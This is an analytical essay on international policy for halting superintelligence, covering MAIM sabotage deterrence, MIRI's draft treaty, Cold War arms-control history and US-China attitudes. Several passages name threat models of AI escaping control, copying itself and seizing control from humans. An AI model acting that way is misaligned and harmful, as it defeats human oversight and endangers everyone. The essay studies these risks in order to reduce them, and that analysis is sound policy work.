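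Governments may have the capacity for sabotage, but there is less evidence that they intend to use it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (early 2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND saw no sign that Washington or Beijing was thinking this way. Karl Mueller suggests in Perry World House's collection that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

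Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage without rules would be dangerous. They want governments to discuss what would provoke an attack, avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a race, and eventually let inspectors in.

### The two plans it is meant to replace

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would stop developing AI if tests revealed dangerous abilities. They point out that armed forces want some of those abilities, such as advanced hacking. Without verification and a threat of force, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret, and so would continue too.

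This is a good objection to a promise that nobody can check, but a weaker one to MIRI's draft agreement, which includes inspections and enforcement.

Hendrycks and colleagues are just as critical of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect China to notice such a project and probably attack it.

### Deterring officials who trust their own engineers

For MAIM to deter officials, they only have to believe that a rival would attack their superintelligence project, not that the superintelligence would escape. MAIM could therefore deter the officials whom alignment pessimists find hardest to persuade.

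In the earlier worked example, an official who put the risk of losing control at 5% expected a payoff of +50 from racing while the rival halted. Suppose the rival has a probability s of wrecking the project, which would give the racing state a payoff of −K. The expected payoff from racing becomes (1 − s) × 50 − sK, so racing stops being worthwhile once s exceeds 50/(50 + K).

| Cost of a wrecked project (K) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
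|---|---|
| 0 (the state loses only the prize) | 100% |
| 10 (it also loses a large investment) | 83% |
| 100 (as bad as defeat by the rival) | 33% |
| 900 (as bad as losing control, for example a nuclear war) | 5% |

The top row resembles an objection from Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and other colleagues at RAND. They argue that a government loses its programme whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well try to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the government would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions and give its rivals time to prepare something stronger.

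Deterrence is harder than it looks from the bottom row, because the state making the threat also has to be willing to risk war. In the same example, a state that stands by while its rival races expects −140. If a strike would certainly stop the project but might start a war valued at −900, the strike is worth it only when the chance of war is below about 16%. A state that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction would accept almost any chance of war. The governments most likely to carry out the threat are therefore those that most dread losing, and they would also need the most reassurance before agreeing to a halt.

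### Whether it amounts to a halt

If MAIM worked, nobody would build superintelligence while it lasted. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as an alternative to a race because each side's threats would slow the other down. MAIM's supporters could claim that it offers much of what a halt does without needing Washington and Beijing to trust each other.

| | MAIM | MIRI's draft agreement |
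|---|---|---|
| What states give up | Fully automated AI research and other bids for dominance | Training runs above a fixed size, and some research on algorithms |
| How they check on each other | Mostly spying, with inspections later | Inspections, chip tracking and spying |
| What happens to a state that persists | Any threatened rival may sabotage it | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the work |
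| How long it lasts | Some years, until states have a more stable arrangement | Until alignment research succeeds, perhaps decades |

Both plans ultimately rely on force. In a 2023 TIME article calling for an international moratorium, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The plans differ more in where states would have to stop. MIRI's draft would stop developers well short of today's largest training runs, while MAIM would let them keep building better models until research was almost fully automated. Hendrycks and colleagues say their measures are meant to stabilise progress rather than halt it, and they also want the United States to stay competitive in AI.

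Alignment pessimists should worry about that remaining stretch of development. An AI system could escape before its developers fully automated research, and so before any foreign government had a reason to intervene. If deterrence broke down, states would also be close to superintelligence, which is when Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks cheating is most advantageous.

### Finding a line and watching it

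David Abecassis, who later helped draft MIRI's agreement, doubts that governments could tell when a rival had gone too far. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he notes that AI is taking over AI research gradually, so a company could automate a little more each month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. A model's abilities can also grow after training, when developers give it new tools. If developers can't predict how capable their next model will be, foreign spies will also struggle to predict it.

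Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. A minor act of sabotage could also warn a government that it had gone too far. But a vague threat is harder to apply to the automation of research than to an attack on the American power grid. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, while research is automated inside a company's computers, so the two sides might not agree on what has happened.

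Abecassis also worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months to years. Progress could also be too slow for MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could get a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. If neither could, a government would have little reason to attack.

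Inspections would help with all of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspectors to detect the crossing. It could threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but then it would be using blackmail to get inspections. Rivals might resist, or show inspectors only what they chose to.

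### Sabotage that only delays, and sabotage that starts a war

Covert sabotage may be too weak to stop a determined government. Developers who find that somebody has spoiled a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI's essay gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects slowed down, but even physical attacks never stopped AI development in these games.

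Stronger attacks bring a greater risk of war. Mazarr and colleagues think neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Both governments would also be watching for an ambiguous moment of danger, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but they don't think this makes it unworkable. They add that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

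That reply is only partly convincing. A race could lead to war without any doctrine of sabotage, but an announced threat of sabotage might also lead governments to hide their projects or spread them across many sites, which would make the projects harder to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja ask governments not to do this, but many American security specialists want projects to be harder to spy on or attack. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI want much tighter protection against spies. Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that could survive an attack, and Mazarr would combine that with promises not to attack first. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies could resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

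Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the chance that MAIM would slow AI down, using the case where China tries to stop the United States:

- 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- 60% that China would then mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months
- 60% that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

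The product of these estimates is about 25%. They are one person's guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a lot. But a 25% chance of a delay that might last only six months would disappoint anyone who expects alignment research to take decades.

### Why pessimists disagree about it

Delaney thinks people's views of MAIM depend on how hard they expect alignment to be and how bad they think a nuclear war would be. Someone who believes alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may want to force a slowdown even if it involves some military strikes. Someone who agrees with them about AI may still prefer to avoid the confrontation because they think a nuclear war could ruin humanity's long-term future.

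Some also hope deterrence would lead to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary governments won't accept a halt until they can detect and stop cheating, and that they won't build the means to do so without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage could be that reason. A government might first threaten its rival's data centres, then exchange inspections with the rival to avoid false alarms, and finally agree to a stricter limit because it could now enforce one.

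Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that governments publicly agree to punish any state that cheats by more than it gained. This could strengthen any treaty, but a state that controlled a superintelligence might be impossible to punish. Manheim suggests that the agreement could also show a future superintelligence how to remedy a violation, though alignment pessimists wouldn't expect the superintelligence to care.

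Other pessimists expect the threats to lead to war first. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high in their sabotage scenario. If alignment takes decades, governments would have to get through false alarms and changes of leadership for that whole time without a single crisis escalating into war. Warning Beijing about superintelligence could make such a crisis more likely. Delaney lists greater Chinese concern about an American race among the things that would make MAIM work better, but a campaigner who raised that concern might prompt China to launch a cyberattack rather than negotiate a treaty.

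Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but set the line that triggers it much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Governments can see these more easily, and they would have years rather than weeks to react. The earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also make deterrence a way of enforcing a halt, and governments would have to give up much more than they would under MAIM.

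Officials could also threaten sabotage without accepting any restraint themselves. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a September report that urged the United States to consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI, and to start preparing drills. *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal"; WinFuture, 2026) links the report's author, Jacob Stokes, to the think tank CNAS. Under MAIM, American data centres would be exposed to the same threat. If the United States prepared to strike China's data centres while protecting its own, it would be using sabotage to win the race.

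## When security establishments accepted or refused limits on weapons

Since 1945, scientists and advisers have several times told officials that a weapon was too dangerous to build or keep, and the officials had to decide whether to give it up when a rival might not. American and Soviet leaders failed to agree on controlling atomic energy in 1946, and President Truman chose to develop the hydrogen bomb in 1950. But President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences.

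### Atomic energy, 1946

In March 1946 a State Department committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who soon became head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. It warned that inspections alone couldn't prevent an atomic arms race, because any country with its own uranium plants could secretly use them to make bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Cheating would then be easy to recognise, since a national uranium plant would break the rules whatever its stated purpose.

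Much of the plan came from physicists who had helped build the bomb, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951, governments took seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive, because the bomb had shocked them.

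The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, no great power could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and negotiate controls afterwards. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year.

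Each government wanted the other to take the bigger risk. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, while the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its uranium and put off building its own bomb. According to other research that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A country that was behind in AI could see a halt the same way if it froze every country where it stood.

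Better terms might not have saved the plan. Truman was only half persuaded that atomic energy needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a 2026 journal article on the history of the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

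That test led some American scientists and politicians to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to go ahead. The committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight members present opposed the programme.

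Their reasons resembled those of today's alignment pessimists. Six of them wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage and that nobody should ever build the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called its very existence "a danger to humanity as a whole" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. They thought foreign tests would probably be detectable even without inspectors.

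The advisers also argued on military grounds that if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the same report, they asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so they weren't opposed to nuclear weapons in general. They thought the Super was possible and gave it a better than even chance of working within five years.

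Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, sent Truman the commission's views in November. The five commissioners split three to two against going ahead. They agreed on most of the facts, including that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as fast as America could, that the bomb had no apparent peaceful use, and that perhaps ten of them might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. They also agreed that the bomb might not greatly increase the damage America could do in retaliation by 1956.

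The commissioners disagreed about what would happen if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, who were in the minority, wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean thought that renouncing it could give Moscow a monopoly and would shake the confidence of America's allies. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss argued more broadly that America "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy".

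The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States didn't, and that American restraint would not stop other countries from building it. They thought these points decisively outweighed any moral objections. They also wanted to keep the subject secret, whereas the scientific advisers had asked for a public statement.

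On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. That condition had little effect, since nobody was close to agreeing on such a plan. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954.

The advisers were about the best messengers an advocate of a halt could have had. They had built the atomic bomb, had access to the secrets and could speak to military men in military terms. They were asking the government to give up a weapon that had no civilian value and might not work. They still lost, because opposing officials cared more about being the only side without it. In the earlier assurance game, such officials would halt only if they were confident their rival would too.

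### Whether restraint would have been safe

The Joint Chiefs were partly right about Soviet intentions. Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since at least June 1948, according to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet leaders discussed speeding up their own programme within four days of Truman's directive, and formally ordered the work on 26 February 1950.

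But part of the Soviet effort was itself a response to what Soviet leaders believed America was doing. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes how reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs convinced them that the United States had an intensive hydrogen bomb programme, so they enlarged their own. The American work had a low priority at the time.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the scientists' advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumes that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway.

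| | First large American hydrogen bomb test | First large Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most likely case | By about April 1956 | 1957 or 1958, perhaps later |

At worst, the United States would have been a few months behind. That wouldn't have changed the balance of power, because it takes years to turn a successful test into a usable arsenal. York thinks the Soviet bomb would probably have come later without the American tests, which showed Soviet physicists that a much better design existed. Goncharov supports this. After a huge American explosion in March 1954, Soviet physicists concluded that their rivals had found an effective method, and they worked it out themselves within weeks.

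York concedes that the chance of the Soviet Union also holding back was much less than even, but argues that America could have held back at little risk because it had plenty of atomic bombs and could have caught up.

This would reassure an official who thinks of superintelligence as just another powerful technology, but not one who thinks it would give its owner a decisive advantage, because by the time the country noticed it was behind, it might be too late to catch up. So an advocate who has convinced officials that superintelligence would be decisive can't also tell them that halting alone would be as safe as York thought it was in 1950.

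### Biological weapons, 1969–72

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research. He said the weapons themselves were part of the danger because they could have uncontrollable effects and start global epidemics. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to the claim that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it.

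Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons followed a review that Melvin Laird, his defence secretary, had requested. Officials doubted that the weapons would be useful in war, since they act slowly and depend on the weather. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so they might help poorer enemies more than they helped America. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some capacity to make them, but Nixon overruled them and didn't wait for the Soviet Union to give up its own.

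American field tests in the 1960s suggested that biological weapons could work over large areas, so officials had to be persuaded that the weapons weren't worth having. This gives some encouragement to people who want to persuade them of the same thing about superintelligence. But the argument was easier to make about a weapon that duplicated something the country already had.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had shut down its programme. The Soviet programme also supported a large network of laboratories and officials with reasons to keep it going.

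In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another decade. A government can evidently harm its own people with a dangerous technology and still keep it, at least when the harm is local and officials can hide the cause. Alignment pessimists expect the first serious failure of a superintelligence to be far worse than Sverdlovsk, but smaller accidents with weaker AI might have as little effect on policy.

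The Soviet cheating did not greatly endanger the United States, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that halted its work on superintelligence while its rival secretly continued might have no such protection.

### Missile defences, 1972

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the most encouraging case for advocates, because security officials on both sides accepted a limit for security reasons and mostly kept to it for thirty years.

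American arms control experts argued in the 1960s that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. Each superpower held back partly because the other could retaliate after an attack. A defence might not stop a full-scale strike, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being attacked. That could tempt its owner to strike first. The enemy would also build more missiles to overcome the defence.

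Many of these experts had taken part in a joint seminar at Harvard and MIT, and some went on to work in government. Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was indignant at the idea of giving up weapons that protected people. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Historians can point to several reasons for the change, including years of meetings between scientists and Soviet fear that the Americans would build a better system.

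The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptor missiles per site, and a 1974 agreement cut this to one site each. Satellites could detect the large radars that a national defence would need, so neither side had to let in inspectors. The United States spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk this way in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

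The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little that they could have used when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. A defence that could stop thousands of warheads was far beyond the technology of the time, and an attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. American support for the treaty fell once defences looked more useful. President Reagan launched a large research programme on missile defence in 1983, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty to build defences against countries with small arsenals.

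### Races against rivals who weren't racing

Security officials have also rushed to build weapons because they wrongly believed that a rival was already building them. The physicist Leó Szilárd helped persuade them. In 1933, Szilárd worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might happen, and he kept the idea secret for years, hoping Nazi Germany wouldn't learn of it. After German chemists split the uranium atom, he helped write Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible.

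It was reasonable to fear a German bomb in 1939. But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale effort, because it would take too long to affect the war and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. American scientists didn't achieve their first chain reaction until that December, so they did most of the work on the Manhattan Project after the German decision. At its peak the project consumed about 0.4% of American GDP.

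The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb to deter. No other scientist left for that reason. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 others signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. The petition didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Daniel Ellsberg had a similar experience in the late 1950s as a young analyst at the RAND Corporation. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps even 1959, and thousands later in the decade. With hundreds, it might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg thought preventing this was extremely urgent, and he didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

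The Soviet government decided in 1958 not to build a large force of its early missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, but Daniel Ellsberg recalls in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg came to believe that his work at RAND had made the world more dangerous.

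| Race | What officials feared | When the rival chose not to compete | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A German bomb | June 1942 | Built and used the bomb |
| Long-range missiles | A Soviet force large enough for a surprise attack | 1958 | Rapidly built up their own missiles |
| Biological weapons | Secret American work, in breach of the convention | November 1969 | Greatly expanded the Soviet programme |

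In all three cases, correct information didn't stop the race. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb, and American missile production continued after the missile gap disappeared. Secrecy made the mistakes harder to correct. The US Army and Navy doubted the high estimates of Soviet missiles, but the Air Force's figures had more influence on people like Ellsberg, who trusted them partly because they were classified.

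Officials have also underestimated their rivals. Many Americans expected the Soviet Union to take ten years or more to build an atomic bomb, but it took four, with help from spies. An official who always assumed that reports of a race were false would have been wrong then. A more sensible policy would be to spend heavily on finding out what the rival is doing before joining a race, and to decide beforehand what evidence would justify leaving it.

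Szilárd's history is especially uncomfortable for people who want to warn security officials about superintelligence. He understood the danger of the atomic bomb years before most people did, warned the government, and helped bring about the weapon, which he then spent decades trying to control. But Szilárd asked the government to get ahead of Germany, while advocates of a halt are asking it to stop the development of superintelligence.

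### What Sears found across his cases

Sears's thesis on why governments fail to deal with dangers to humanity covered atomic energy, biological weapons and AI, as well as seven other cases in less detail.

| Great powers at least partly treated it as a threat to humanity | They didn't |
|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | A general ban on nuclear weapons |
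| Nuclear winter | Artificial intelligence |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Global warming |
| | The climate emergency |
| | Loss of biodiversity |

In the cases where limits failed, the great powers never agreed that the danger was serious enough to put ahead of their rivalry. Scientists who spoke for humanity had some influence over atomic energy at first, but they lost it to people who wanted to preserve the American lead or, in Moscow, to end that lead.

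The list gives advocates some hope, since governments agreed to act in four cases out of ten. But those agreements required fairly little of the great powers. They kept their own nuclear weapons while trying to stop other countries from getting them, and chemical companies found substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In most of the failed cases, the great powers would have had to give up something they valued, such as nuclear weapons or cheap fossil fuels. This difference could explain the results about as well as Sears's contrast between the nation and humanity does.

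Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute written after Sears's death, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given the scale of Soviet cheating. Belfield also suggests that Sears overlooked the limits on missile defences, an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find that no attempt to present nuclear weapons as a threat to all humanity has succeeded, although Sears counted efforts against their spread as a partial success.

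### Whether superintelligence fits the pattern

In the four weapons cases, security officials accepted limits when they saw little use for the weapon or when mutual restraint left their deterrent intact. No major power in these cases gave up a weapon that its military badly wanted.

| Case | How useful it seemed to officials | Deterrent if both sides kept to the limit | How easily they could detect cheating | Result |
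|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | Very | America would lose its bombs, and the Soviet Union would never get any | Fairly easily, if the international authority worked | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Very, to the Joint Chiefs | Intact, because America had atomic bombs | Probably easily, once somebody tested one | America built it |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Not very, to most American officials | Intact | Hardly at all | America gave them up, the Soviet Union cheated |
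| Missile defences, 1972 | Not very, against a large attack | Intact, which was the purpose | Easily, by satellite | Lasted until 2002 |
| Superintelligence | Very, if they could control it | Intact | Data centres fairly easily, algorithm research less so | Unknown |

The hydrogen bomb case shows that officials may refuse limits even when their deterrent is intact. The scientific advisers thought America's atomic bombs would be enough whatever the Soviet Union did, but the Joint Chiefs weren't willing to rely on those bombs. Officials have to feel that an agreement would leave them safe even if the other side broke it.

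If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal, an agreement not to build it would preserve both countries' ability to retaliate, as the missile defence treaty did. Advocates could present a halt to military officials as a way to protect deterrence, which those officials already understand and value. Unlike the 1946 plan, a halt wouldn't require them to give up any weapon they have now.

But officials who believed that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal would also have a strong reason to cheat on a treaty, and to fear that their rival would. This is Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty. In 1972, by contrast, neither side could have won the Cold War by secretly building a few hundred extra interceptors.

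Superintelligence would also have benefits well beyond war. The Atomic Energy Commission saw no peaceful use for the hydrogen bomb, and nobody expected medical benefits from anthrax bombs. A halt would mean giving up some of the medical discoveries and economic growth that people expect from AI, a larger loss than in any of the four cases.

The best reason to expect a different outcome is that superintelligence might endanger its owner even if nobody used it as a weapon. The Joint Chiefs wanted a hydrogen bomb because they could store it and threaten to use it. They worried about a Soviet bomb, and an American one was a plausible remedy. If nobody could control a superintelligence, an American one wouldn't protect the country from a Chinese one. It would be of little use to anyone, like the weapons that officials have been willing to give up.

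Whether officials think they could control a superintelligence therefore matters more than how dangerous they think it would be. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 warned of danger to all mankind and lost, partly because their opponents could accept everything they said about the bomb's power and want it more for that reason. But to support a halt over loss of control, officials would have to believe, before anyone had built a superintelligence, that their own engineers would lose control of it. The Soviet response to the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak also suggests that some governments would tolerate considerable danger from their own technology.

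An official might also believe that control is difficult but possible with enough effort. That official could treat superintelligence like the hydrogen bomb, which the advisers had said might not work, and ask for a larger budget.

### How far these cases can support a conclusion

Four cases are too few to estimate how likely a halt is. They all took place within 26 years and involved the same two rivals, so they may reflect the Cold War more than how security officials behave in general. In both cases where Americans accepted limits, the weapon seemed of little use and the deterrent stayed intact. The cases therefore don't show whether an intact deterrent alone would be enough for officials to accept limits on something as useful as superintelligence.

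There is also a risk of circular reasoning, since it is easy to conclude afterwards that a weapon wasn't very useful because officials gave it up. That risk is smaller for biological weapons and missile defences, because American officials expressed doubts about them at the time. But Soviet officials thought the same biological weapons were worth a vast secret programme, which suggests that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on who is judging it, and those judgements change.

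The cases are most useful for ruling out simple claims. Security establishments sometimes accept limits, so a critic can't assume that telling them about superintelligence must lead to a race. But a warning from respected experts about a danger to humanity, like the one scientists gave in 1949, isn't enough to make them accept limits.

Nuclear history is also an imperfect guide to AI. Hatz lists the usual objections, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies do much of the work, and that experts disagree more about its risks. AI is also digital, harder to detect, and quick to change. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because the differences help explain why a policy that worked for one might fail for the other. Satellites could count missile radars because a national defence needed large ones. Satellites can also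 find large data centres, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

The timing is also different, which could help a halt, because nobody has built superintelligence yet. In 1946 one of the two rivals already had the bomb, and in 1969 and 1972 officials were limiting weapons they had or were building. Of the four cases, only the hydrogen bomb decision was about whether to create something that didn't exist, and in that case the proposal for restraint failed.

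*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* explains why waiting is risky. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about how dangerous they were. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defence plans around the weapons and found them hard to give up. The article suggests that the same might happen with AI if the chance of disaster in any one year seemed low. Each government would then have a reason to accept a little more risk and leave the problem to its successors.

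## Whether the United States and China can fear the same thing

A mutual halt would need both American and Chinese officials to be convinced that nobody could control a superintelligence. In 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said several times that people must keep control of the technology, but neither government has agreed to slow AI development.

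### How one side's precautions alarm the other

Countries can make each other less safe without wanting to. One builds up its army because it fears an attack. Its neighbour can't tell whether the army is only for defence, so it builds up too, and both end up more afraid. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI often meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own computers or break into somebody else's.

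A warning can start the same cycle. If a briefing persuades the Pentagon that superintelligence may arrive soon and that a halt might become necessary, officials might tighten security at AI companies, make sensitive research secret and buy more chips to keep their options open. Chinese spies would notice the security and the chips but not the reasons for them, and the secrecy would hide any restraint, so they could reasonably report that the United States was preparing to race.

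Chinese leaders might act on that report even if it was wrong. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. James Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, but a government that feared its rival was about to gain that ability might still attack first. Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack: protect AI facilities so well that it would fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival, for example by being open or sharing technology. Reassurance fits a halt better than the other two, which can make the security dilemma worse because a country that fortifies its data centres may seem to be planning something.

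Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, also argues from uncertainty, but for speeding up. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that faster, more open development would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and countries careless, and that the consequences get worse as AI improves. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, which governments in a race have little reason to offer. But she identifies a problem for advocates of a halt, because a halt could prolong the uncertainty for decades, with each government wondering whether the other had really stopped.

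### What happens when the message names China

Advocates in Washington are tempted to mention China because it gets the attention of both Democrats and Republicans, but doing so could weaken support for a joint halt. A joint halt depends on trusting China to keep its promise, and most reasons to fear China are also reasons to expect it to cheat. A briefing about Chinese spies and ambitions could make officials trust China less and fear losing to it more, and officials who fear losing need more trust before they will agree to halt.

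American leaders already combine the two dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks with China on AI, said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). When Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

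A message about loss of control doesn't have this problem if it covers everyone's AI. If American officials fear that an American company could lose control of its own model, they have a reason to restrain that company, which would also make China safer. Officials in each country would then have little to fear if the message persuaded officials in the other.

The message could still alarm Chinese officials. They might take in only the claim that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, or see the message as an attempt to keep China in second place, much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. An advocate could reduce this suspicion by asking for limits that would stop American projects first.

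### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Chinese government documents have discussed loss of control for several years. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A revision a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework also covers many other risks, and it is a guide to developing AI safely that doesn't suggest anyone should stop.

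Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official Chinese account of Xi Jinping's talks with President Trump in September, reports Xi saying that people must keep control of AI and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse. He said that both are major AI powers that compete but have even more room to cooperate, and that they should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

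Xi might have used "human control" to mean preventing a superintelligence from escaping, as an alignment pessimist would hope, but he might instead have meant that officers should approve AI-assisted attacks, or that the Communist Party should control what chatbots tell people. The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in many of these statements, means both safety and security, so a promise to deal with AI's *anquan* risks could refer to accidents, hackers or foreign governments.

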